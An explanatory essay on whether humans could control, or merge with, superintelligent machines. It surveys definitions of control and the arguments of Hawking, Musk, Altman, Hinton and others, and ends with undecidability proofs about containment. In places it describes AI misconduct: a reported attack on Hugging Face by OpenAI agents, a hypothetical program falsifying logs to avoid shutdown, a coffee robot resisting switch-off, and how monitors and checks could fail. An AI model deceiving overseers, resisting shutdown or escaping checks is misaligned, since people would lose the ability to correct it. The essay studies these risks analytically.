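# Whether humans can control, or merge with, machines far more capable than themselves

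## What it means to control a more capable machine, or to merge with one

People have worried about losing control of intelligent machines for almost as long as they have built computers. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the concern, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research by an international group of experts. Most proposed remedies are of two kinds. People could find ways to stay in control of machines more capable than themselves, or they could keep pace by merging their minds with such machines, an idea that Elon Musk has done much to spread.

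The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book, defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that such a system could run hundreds of times faster than a person, hold huge amounts of information at once, and form groups larger and more effective than any human group. The capability gap is the difference between a machine's abilities and those of its overseer, the person or weaker system that checks, corrects or stops it. The gap can be wide in one kind of work and absent in another.

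No AI system had met Bostrom's definition by late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would let them do so. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

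### Setting goals and getting them

Much of the writing on "losing control" of AI never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Travelling faster than light doesn't qualify because it isn't plausibly attainable, and winning the lottery doesn't qualify because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. The paper also excludes goals that will be met whatever people do, so humanity does not control the sunrise.

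One of their own examples, a delivery company, can carry all four of the requirements that they attach to control.

The company has to set goals and be able to change them. Its goal is to deliver parcels on time and at a profit. If snow closes a road, the company must pick another route or another form of transport, or decide that the delivery is no longer worth the money. If it kept sending trucks to the closed road, it would have lost some control even if every truck worked.

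Control also needs a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Someone or something finds out where the trucks are, decides what to do, acts, and then checks what changed. Chin and colleagues borrow a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), which holds that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they are trying to influence. A dispatcher using last year's map will give bad orders. When the loop acts on people, it mostly does so indirectly. For example, the company cannot drive the truck itself, so it offers the driver a bonus for meeting a delivery target.

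Control also requires what Ashby called requisite variety, meaning that the range of available responses has to match the range of disturbances. A firm with one truck and one usable road copes only while nothing goes wrong. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the second counts towards control. Spare trucks, for example, do not help if company rules forbid the dispatcher to send them out.

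Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole, but only where they affect each other. It doesn't matter to a delivery company if a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it does matter if he wants to finish early by dumping parcels. The company can control its deliveries without deciding how he takes each corner.

Variety and alignment are in tension. A driver with more discretion can handle more kinds of trouble but also has more ways to depart from what the company wants. The tension would be greater if a machine far more capable than the managers replaced the driver, because much of the machine's value would lie in responses that the managers could neither think of nor check.

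Chin and colleagues also write control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it and returns "yes" if the goal is reasonable and the system has a high chance of reaching it. An entity is in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for some system available to it. A person or company can therefore control one goal and not another. For example, a firm may control its delivery times but not its fuel costs. Anyone claiming that "humans" have or lack control therefore needs to specify which humans, and over what.

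In Chin and colleagues' sense of control, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without commanding the AI systems around them. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Chin and colleagues therefore think that systems far below superintelligence can already cause loss of control.

However, the definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the goal-setter and the context, so people who had limited their ambitions to what a powerful machine allowed might still count as being in control. Chin and colleagues partly answer this objection by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some area of life as a partial loss of control, but they give no standard for how much people should be free to want.

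### A stricter standard

In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, Aguirre (2025) says that "meaningful human control" requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that nobody could meet these five conditions for a superintelligence.

His list is more demanding than most. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not mention understanding it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension and instruction as abilities separate from control, and uses "control" for what people can still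 do when they have failed to understand or instruct the system, such as shutting it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries.

Whether people are in control depends on the definition used. Suppose the delivery company buys a superhuman dispatching program. No manager can follow its reasoning, but parcels arrive, and the program adjusts when the managers change the target. The company is in control of its deliveries by Chin and colleagues' definition, but it does not meet Aguirre's requirement of comprehensibility.

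Writers often confuse alignment with control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends. They hold that alignment with its developers is enough to keep a system controllable but is not strictly necessary, since safeguards might also contain a misaligned system. They add that researchers dispute whether any safeguards would suffice for highly capable systems. Aguirre disagrees that alignment is enough. He argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would exceed people so far in speed and complexity that control over it would become impossible or meaningless. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Uuk and colleagues mean that developers can reliably predict or steer the system, which does not require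 anyone to understand its reasons.

Even with an obedient machine, people must decide how much latitude to give it in interpreting orders. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four kinds of control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Suppose a manager tells a dispatching program to get a parcel to a customer by noon. Under explicit control, the program does exactly that, even if it means speeding or driving across lawns. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and assumes that speed limits apply. Under intention-based control, it works out that the manager wants a satisfied customer and, knowing that the customer's shop closes at eleven, delivers the parcel before then. Under delegated control, it sends the parcel without an order because it predicts that the manager would approve. As control moves from explicit to delegated, people are better protected from their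 own badly worded commands but less able to foresee what the machine will do.

### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that avoid or oppose human oversight. It might hide what it is doing from its users or make itself hard to shut down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require both capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way.

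People can lose control passively, without any resistance from the machine, by handing over decisions until they can no longer follow or reverse them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, they might do this because the decisions come too fast or in too complex a form for anyone to review, because they come to trust the system and stop checking its decisions, or because a rival who delegates more would otherwise pull ahead. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a wide capability gap contributes to this process, as the more capable party visibly does better on one problem after another and its routine work gradually displaces human governance.

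A dispatching program that falsified its logs so that managers would leave it running would be a case of active loss of control. If the company's last human route-planner retired ten years ago and no parcel can move without the program, the loss is passive, even if managers can still switch the program off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. It says human intervention requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity.

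Someone might also give up control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both intentional and accidental loss of control. The 2025 safety report cites a founding figure of modern machine learning who wrote that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

Researchers have mostly studied active, unintended loss of control. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss out of their assessment, and the 2025 report says it has received particularly little study. The scarcity of evidence on passive loss is therefore a weak reason to think it is less dangerous.

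### Commanding, being ruled kindly, and joining

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate three outcomes that differ in who makes the decisions. People might command the machine, the machine might rule them kindly, or they might become part of it.

*Keep the Future Human* describes a spectrum between command and kind rule. It runs from an AI system that is obedient, or "loyal", to its user to one that is more "sovereign", driven by its own goals and constraints but still acting broadly in the interest of human wellbeing. The owner of the delivery company might do very well under a sovereign program, with her parcels arriving and her dividends growing, but she would no longer decide whether the firm should deliver parcels at all. Chin and colleagues' definition of control covers deciding what one wants as well as getting it. Kind rule would therefore be a failure of control, even though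 it would be a success of alignment in the broad sense of serving human interests. It could be true both that an aligned superintelligence would treat people well and that nobody could control it.

The owner has lost agency, the capacity to form her own goals and bring about results through her own choices. She may not notice, because the program could still have her press "approve" and let her feel that she runs the firm. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the sense of agency, and it doesn't always match what a person has actually caused. So a person's report that she feels in charge is not enough to show that she is, whether she supervises a machine or has one implanted in her brain.

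### Degrees of merging

Merging means joining a human mind to a machine so closely that the two act as one decision-maker. Some writers class it as a method of control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reproduces Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence, which includes "augmentation", or adding AI to a "benign" system such as the human brain. The hope is that a mind with decent motives would keep them as it became more capable. Yampolskiy, however, concludes that no form of control is both safe and desirable, and that some would "require us to become something not compatible with being human".

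In Chin and colleagues' terms, whoever sets the goals and the system that achieves them may overlap to any extent. In a full merger they overlap completely, so no overseer stands outside the machine. This removes the gap between supervisor and supervised, but the parts of the merged being may still not be aligned with each other. The human part may contribute a great deal to a decision or almost nothing, so the merged being could be firmly in control even if the person who merged with the machine was not.

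The loosest degree is constant use of outside tools, as when a person consults an AI model by screen or voice before every message and purchase. This becomes merging only if she relies on the model so heavily that her decisions can no longer be separated from its own. She can stop, but Chin and colleagues list the decay of decision-making skills after long use of AI among the ways people lose control, so stopping may be harder than she expects.

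A brain–computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. If the computer runs an AI system, the system can turn brain activity into text or movement, and a device that writes signals could send results back to the brain. The system may also guess what the person is about to do and finish it for her, which makes it hard to tell whether she or the system chose the action.

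In the closest form of merger, machinery replaces brain tissue, taking over one function at first and, in the extreme case, all of them. Yampolskiy asks that any path people take with AI have an "undo" button. Outside tools come closest to having one. A person can switch off an interface, and surgeons may be able to remove an implanted one. Once machinery has replaced the tissue, there may be no working brain function to go back to.

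### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so evidence about control and merging has to come from elsewhere. Public arguments and analogies, such as those Stephen Hawking and Musk presented to a wide audience, can show which dangers people have in mind and suggest mechanisms, but an analogy proves nothing about a machine that differs from the thing it is compared to.

Formal results apply more widely, because a theorem holds for every machine that satisfies its assumptions, but real machines may not satisfy them. The 2025 safety report points out that some key models of power-seeking AI make the false simplifying assumption that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely. Philosophical argument can test whether a proposal is coherent, for instance whether the person who merges would still be the one deciding, but not whether engineers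 could build what it describes.

Experiments have measured what happens when weaker people or models supervise stronger ones, and when people share decisions with machines. The gaps in capability they test are much smaller than the one at issue, and laboratory settings are artificial. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to active loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, on whether they measured the right thing, covered all of it and would generalise to real use. None scored high on generalising. The reviewers rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The models covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. The reviewers suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could be realistic enough to do much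 better.

Clinical trials of brain implants can show how much information a device carries and how its recipients fare. But most trials enroll only a few severely disabled people, so they do not show what an implant would do for a healthy person trying to keep up with AI. Deployed systems offer more realistic evidence than laboratory tests, but observers count only the failures that somebody detects, and Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe ones may be impossible to detect or trace. Surveys record beliefs, and experts' beliefs about loss of control vary so widely that an average would describe few of them. The 2025 safety report found some experts who think it implausible and others who think it likely.

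## What Hawking, Musk and others have claimed

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave different warnings, though popular accounts often treat them as the same. Hawking mostly warned that machines would supersede people, while Musk spent years proposing that people merge with machines as a remedy. By 2026 Musk was saying that people would probably lose control anyway.

### Hawking: people could not compete

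In one of his earliest statements on the subject, Hawking called for humans to merge with machines. He told the German magazine *Focus*, in an interview published in September 2001, that computers were doubling their performance every 18 months and might develop intelligence and take over. He wanted people to improve themselves by altering their genes and to develop direct connections between brains and computers as quickly as possible, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. British newspapers translated his remarks from the German, so the English wording now in circulation may not be his.

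By 2014 he was asking about control. Hawking's article *'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014), which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, took its cue from a Hollywood film. Its argument runs as follows:

1. No law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
2. A machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design again and again, as I. J. Good realised in 1965.
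3. Such a machine could outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot even understand.
4. The long-term effect of AI therefore depends on whether anyone can control it at all, and people should be working on that now.

The first premise is the most secure, and the only one on which three physicists have special authority. But it shows only that superhuman machines are possible, not that anyone will build them soon. The conclusion also leaves open whether people could control them. To make the question urgent, the article compares AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would simply wait for it to arrive. That is a fair argument for preparing, but people have some influence over what an AI system learns to pursue, while aliens would arrive with their goals already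 formed.

Hawking was blunter in a BBC interview that December, when he said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He argued that a machine could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people could not compete and would be superseded because biological evolution is slow. The argument also assumes that people and machines would be competing for something, and that people could improve only by evolving. Hawking had already rejected the second assumption in 2001.

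Hawking's remarks in 2017 were less consistent than either side of the debate tends to admit. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) reported a speech in Lisbon in which he said that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and that nobody knew which. He was hopeful that people and AI could have harmonious relations if people prepared for the dangers. A week earlier he had told the magazine *Wired* that AI would supersede humanity once it could improve and replicate itself. Quoting only the *Wired* remark makes him sound more certain than he was.

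Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. Its argument is better than the one in the BBC interview because it doesn't depend on rivalry. In a passage quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, he wrote that the real risk is competence, not malice. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, but any ants living in the area to be flooded will drown. Likewise, a superintelligence that was very good at reaching its goals could destroy people without being hostile to them, if its goals did not match theirs.

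The book also predicts that some people will defy the law and edit their genes to improve their memory and lengthen their lives. Unimproved humans would not be able to compete with them, and would presumably die out or become unimportant. This repeats the argument of the BBC interview, with enhanced people in place of machines, and it is a problem for proposals to save humanity by merging with machines. Merging might save those who merged but leave everyone else unable to compete, as Hawking feared AI would do to all humans.

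### Musk: from merging to hoping for kindness

In 2014, as IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) recalls, Musk compared work on AI to "summoning the demon". Three years later he was telling audiences about a possible remedy. At a conference in Dubai, which ITPro's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive* covers, he said that a fast connection to the brain could bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence. His reasoning had roughly four steps:

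1. Machines will become more intelligent than the most intelligent people.
2. What holds people back is mostly bandwidth, the speed of the connection between brain and computer, and particularly the speed at which information gets out of the brain. He put people at 10 bits per second and computers at a trillion. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.)
3. An interface in the brain could make the connection much faster.
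4. People could therefore join forces with AI, which "maybe solves the control problem".

The "maybe" was Musk's, and headline writers tended to drop it. Trials of brain implants can test the second and third premises. Even if both are true, the conclusion needs further support, because a faster connection would let a person exchange more information with an AI without making her the one who decides. Similarly, a manager with a faster telephone line to a brilliant subordinate gets more advice per hour, but she may also approve more of it without checking it.

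Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, in 2016. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said Neuralink's long-term aspiration was symbiosis with AI, which he thought would take about a decade. He also gave a political reason that people quote less often, which was to spread intelligence widely so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it in purely digital form. This reason concerns power among humans, so it could justify implants even if they did nothing to keep AI under control. He added that people had already begun to merge with machines, since their phones and computers formed an extra layer of thought.

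At a presentation in July 2019, Musk said that Neuralink's purpose was to cure important diseases and ultimately to secure humanity's future "relative to AI". Axios's *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reported this alongside the doubts of Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain–computer interfaces at Columbia University. Shepard thought implants in healthy people were unlikely in the near future, because American regulators require benefits that far outweigh the risks of surgery.

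Musk was much gloomier about control in July 2026. When *The Economist* asked him whether people would still be in control in ten years, he said "I think it is unlikely", according to The Indian Express. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he compared the relationship that might follow to the one between humans and chimpanzees. He still thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone, and he described his philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride". According to MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*, he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that month's attack by its agents, so he was not reacting to it.

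Musk gave a fuller version to the biographer Walter Isaacson for the podcast series *The Builders*, recorded on 6 August and broadcast on 20 October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). He supposed that there might one day be a million times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes him in English as saying it was "hard to imagine humans being in control in that scenario", and so "I hope the AI is nice to us". He would like people to stay in charge, according to CafeF's *Tôi hy vọng AI sẽ đối xử tốt với chúng ta*, but he thinks it very unlikely. He does not expect the rich to do any better. In TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*, he predicts that AI will control itself.

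The remedies Musk offered Isaacson include making AI seek the truth and be curious, because a curious AI might prefer a universe in which humanity keeps developing. He also warned against training a model to accept contradictions. His example, in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL satisfied both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies. Because AI systems learn from the internet, Musk would also like people to post fewer stories in which machines turn on humanity.

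None of this gives people a way to overrule the machine. In 2017 Musk hoped people would share in its power, and in 2026 he hoped it would treat them well. The two hopes are compatible, and someone who expects unaided people to lose control might favor merging for that reason. But if the gap were a million to one, it is hard to see why the biological part of a merged mind would be in charge.

Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei told Isaacson why they are not interested in integrating AI into their own minds, according to the show notes of *The Builders podcast* (2026).

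### Altman, Kurzweil and a critic of merging

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, OpenAI head Sam Altman argued for merging as a way to avoid conflict, whereas Musk's argument was about bandwidth. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, Altman reasoned, they will fight, so people and machines would do better as one team. He wrote that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. They could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", he said, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then stops mattering.

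The argument assumes that a superintelligence would want to be dominant, and that merging with it would end the conflict rather than just move it inside the merged being. Altman used "merge" loosely, to cover anything from a close friendship with a chatbot to uploading a brain to a computer. A person and a chatbot who were friends could still disagree. Uploading might leave only one being, but it might not be the person whose brain was uploaded.

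The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic than either of them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps to his old forecast that AI will reach human level by 2029, and he expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the 2030s. He thinks this will multiply human intelligence millions of times by 2045. Musk gives a similar figure, a million, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. They differ because Kurzweil counts the added intelligence as ours. If he is right, there is hardly any question of who controls whom. But he needs an argument that the expanded mind would still be the person's own, and such a large expansion makes that harder to believe.

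In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) attacks the whole idea of merging with machines. Torres asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds and who would be allowed to join, and answers that the billionaires who run the technology industry would never let the masses in. Another objection is that uploaded minds would be a new species, because they would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories at will. Merging would then replace humanity with something else that some humans had chosen to become.

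The objection about ownership applies even to modest forms of merging, since whoever makes an implant and runs its software could have power over the person who has it. Musk's hope of spreading intelligence widely would also depend on prices and patents. The claim that the rich would shut everyone else out is a guess about motives, and a company might instead want as many customers as possible. The objection about species is a serious one against uploading but much weaker against an implant, which leaves the person with her body, her relatives and most of her brain.

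### Would machines want to rule?

Musk, Altman and Hawking all worried about what a more intelligent party does to a less intelligent one. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks this worry confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, for whom rank brought food and mates. AI has no such evolutionary history, so they argued that it need not have this drive unless someone builds it in.

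This is a good reply to Altman's picture of two species fighting for supremacy, but a weaker one to Hawking's anthill, because the builder of the dam has no wish to dominate ants. Russell has pressed a related point against LeCun: a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answers that engineers can write limits into a system's objectives. The disagreement is therefore more about whether engineers can specify goals and limits well enough than about whether machines would lust for power, and LeCun's argument about evolution does not settle whether engineers can do this.

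Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the same Turing Award, agrees that much depends on the goals machines have, but he is far more worried. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because systems more intelligent than people would find ways around the restrictions. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

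### How well the analogies hold

Each of these comparisons is between a weaker party and a stronger one. They are useful only if one can explain what lets the weaker party get its way, if it does, and whether people would have the same advantage over a superintelligence.

Musk has drawn two different lessons from the position of chimpanzees, which survive where humans leave them room but have no say in how humans treat them. In 2018 he told Axios that humans had pushed other primates into small corners of the world, including cages and zoos, and that the same could happen to people. In 2026 he said that humans do not usually bother to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, so AI might have little interest in ruling us.

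People have advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans, because people design the machines, choose what they learn and control their power supply. These advantages matter most early on, while the gap is small, and a defender of the analogy can reply that they would shrink as the gap grew. A remark by Musk himself raises a more interesting difficulty for the analogy. The News International's *Elon Musk discusses AI, robots, and a million-times-larger economy in new podcast* quotes him as telling Isaacson that dolphins and whales are very intelligent, but that their intelligence is worth much less because they can't manipulate complex objects. So intelligence does not bring power by itself. An AI would be limited in a somewhat similar way if it had no access to money, computer networks or robots such as the ones Musk is building.

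The comparison with a fern in command of General Motors is more extreme. It illustrates Aguirre's question of how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. The fern would fail because it can't tell the company what it wants, notice what the company is doing or object. People can do all of these things to some extent, so the comparison is flawed. For example, a person who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still see that it has won.

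The fern comparison better illustrates the difference in speed. If a superintelligence ran 300 times faster than a person, which is within the range Aguirre thinks possible, it would do about ten months of thinking while its overseer took a day to answer a question. The overseer might still set the general direction, as a founder's will can shape a charity long after her death, but could not intervene in much of what happened.

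Hinton's analogy of a mother and baby is more promising, because the baby does get what it needs despite having no authority over its mother and no understanding of her. It does so because evolution has made its crying hard for mothers to ignore, and because relatives, neighbours and the law often step in when a mother fails. Nobody has shown how to build a lasting disposition of this kind into a machine, and there might be nobody capable of stepping in if a superintelligence failed. The gap in ability between people and machines might also keep widening, instead of closing as it does when a child grows up.

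Even if the engineering succeeds, Hinton's proposal would also mean that machines rule humans, though kindly. Humans would control very little, like a baby that can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning but can't refuse a vaccination or choose where the family lives. The mother decides what is good for the baby and often overrules it.

Shareholders seem to have powers that the baby lacks. They usually know far less about a company than its managers do, but they can set its direction and dismiss those managers. They can do this because courts enforce their votes, independent auditors check the accounts, and they could hire replacements. Musk told Isaacson that he needs enough voting control in his companies to remain in charge of them. But a vote works only because managers depend on banks, courts and employees who will respect the result. Shareholders can also hire auditors who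 are as clever as the managers, whereas the only auditor as capable as a superintelligence might be another superintelligence, which somebody would also have to check.

### Why delegation works between people

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* generalizes this last point. People often give power to better-informed experts, and this works when they can monitor the experts, judge their performance and take the power back. The paper argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. It tests this assumption on real institutions, then applies it to a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited role in government.

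Central banks are its clearest example. Politicians let them set interest rates because elected officials are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and appoint new ones. These checks are fairly independent of one another, so if a bank explains its reasoning badly, a legislature can still demand answers or replace the governor.

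The paper argues that the checks would fail together if the gap were large enough. Understanding the machine's reasons, evaluating its answers and knowing when to remove it all depend on the overseer's ability to judge its work independently. Even judging by results might not help, because a superintelligence could change the world in ways that made it hard to say what would have happened otherwise, and could influence the measures people used to assess it.

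The Roman Republic is an example of a system in which a powerful agent gave power back. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The paper attributes the institution's success to three conditions: the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. A superintelligence might meet none of them. It might still accept correction because developers had given it the right values, or because it concluded that keeping people's trust was the best way to do its job. The paper leaves the second possibility open.

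A weak point in the argument is its definition of a "radical" gap as one where overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the usual checks working. It is not surprising that the checks fail under that definition. It is uncertain whether a real machine would open such a gap, and in which kinds of work. Overseers may be able to check some results that they could never have produced. If so, a machine could be far more capable than its overseers without the gap being radical.

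The paper responds to a related objection that it judges a superhuman ruler by standards only humans could meet. It argues that the same standards give mixed verdicts on existing institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a superintelligence could ever have met them.

The paper also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, is an example of the first. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it although its maker kept the method secret. The program was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the company had published it. Better tools for reading a superintelligence's workings could restore much of the oversight if it were opaque only in this way, but not if its reasoning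 were beyond human understanding.

Finally, the paper considers a single superintelligence and concedes that several systems checking one another might do better. Musk made a somewhat similar proposal when he told *The Economist* that leading AI laboratories, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and should warn the American and Chinese governments of any danger. Rivals have roughly equal expertise and a reason to find fault, the same qualities that make auditors useful to shareholders. This could work well for models that human experts can still evaluate. If the experts had to rely on their own AI systems to inspect the models, they would also need to know that those systems were not sharing the same faults or helping each other hide them.

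### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of these people sell the technology they describe. *The Economist*'s article on its interview with Musk, which Hindustan Times republished as *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, remarks that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". One of his companies builds AI systems, another makes humanoid robots, and he plans to power the AI with data centres in space. His earlier pessimism was also convenient, because someone who believes that people must merge with machines to survive has a reason to value his brain-implant company.

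Commercial interests can favour more than one position. MyJoyOnline notes a suspicion that OpenAI, which is seeking a stock-market listing, benefits from talk of how powerful its models are, even when the news is that it lost control of them. Altman's essay on merging and his company's products point towards the same future. Anthropic, whose founders declined to merge, was also preparing to sell shares when their interview appeared. Kurzweil has worked for Google for many years, and LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, formerly Facebook, before starting his own AI company. A commercial motive is less likely for Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and for Hawking, who had no AI company to promote.

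A speaker's interests don't make an argument wrong, and Hawking's anthill analogy would be just as good if someone with a financial interest had made it. Interests matter more when a speaker asks to be believed without giving reasons, as Musk does with his dates. In 2019 he aimed to implant Neuralink's device in humans the following year, but the first person received one in January 2024. His prediction about control in ten years may be better founded, but he bases it on his sense of how fast AI is improving and on a comparison with apes, and he gives no method others could use to reach the same figure.

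The speakers have real expertise, but their claims go beyond it. Hawking could speak with authority about what physics permits, and Hinton and LeCun know how neural networks learn, but nobody has experience of governing a superintelligence. Hinton and LeCun shared a prize for the same line of research, yet they disagree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Their disagreement is a reason not to settle the question by deferring to the more eminent expert.

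The analogies are most useful for finding out what control depends on. Shareholders need enforceable votes and competent auditors, babies need mothers who care about them, and the Senate needed a dictator who was not too far above everyone else. Whether people could have any of these advantages over a superintelligence depends on facts about machines that we can't learn by studying apes or Romans.

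## Formal arguments about whether control is possible

Theorists have tried to reason about such machines by defining a machine or its goal and working out what must follow. Some of the results are mathematical proofs, while others only resemble proofs and rest on premises that people could reasonably reject.

### No checker works for every program

Some computer programs finish their work and stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is to tell, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will stop. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. Suppose someone had such a procedure. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, runs forever if the procedure predicts it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts it will run forever. The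 procedure would be wrong about this program, so a procedure that is right about every program cannot exist.

Manuel Alfonseca and his co-authors applied this to dangerous machines in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They supposed that a perfect harm-checker existed and derived a contradiction:

1. Let Harm be a procedure that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
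2. Write a program called HaltHarm. It takes another program, T, with an input for T, and runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

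Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run, and conclude that nobody could compute such a strategy for it. The theorem rules out only a strategy that blocks every harmful action and permits every harmless one, so a strategy that forbids all action could still prevent harm.

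Inspecting a program may not reveal whether it is safe, even if its code hides nothing. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, though no counterexample has been found below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle also proves that, for a rule of the form "never do this", seeing a program break the rule is enough to show that it is unsafe, but no finite amount of evidence can clear every safe program, because the next step might always be the forbidden one.

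These proofs concern checkers that must handle every possible program, but engineers can choose which programs to build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result but argue that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties, instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. Someone could in principle test it on every input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. Just 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of text, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

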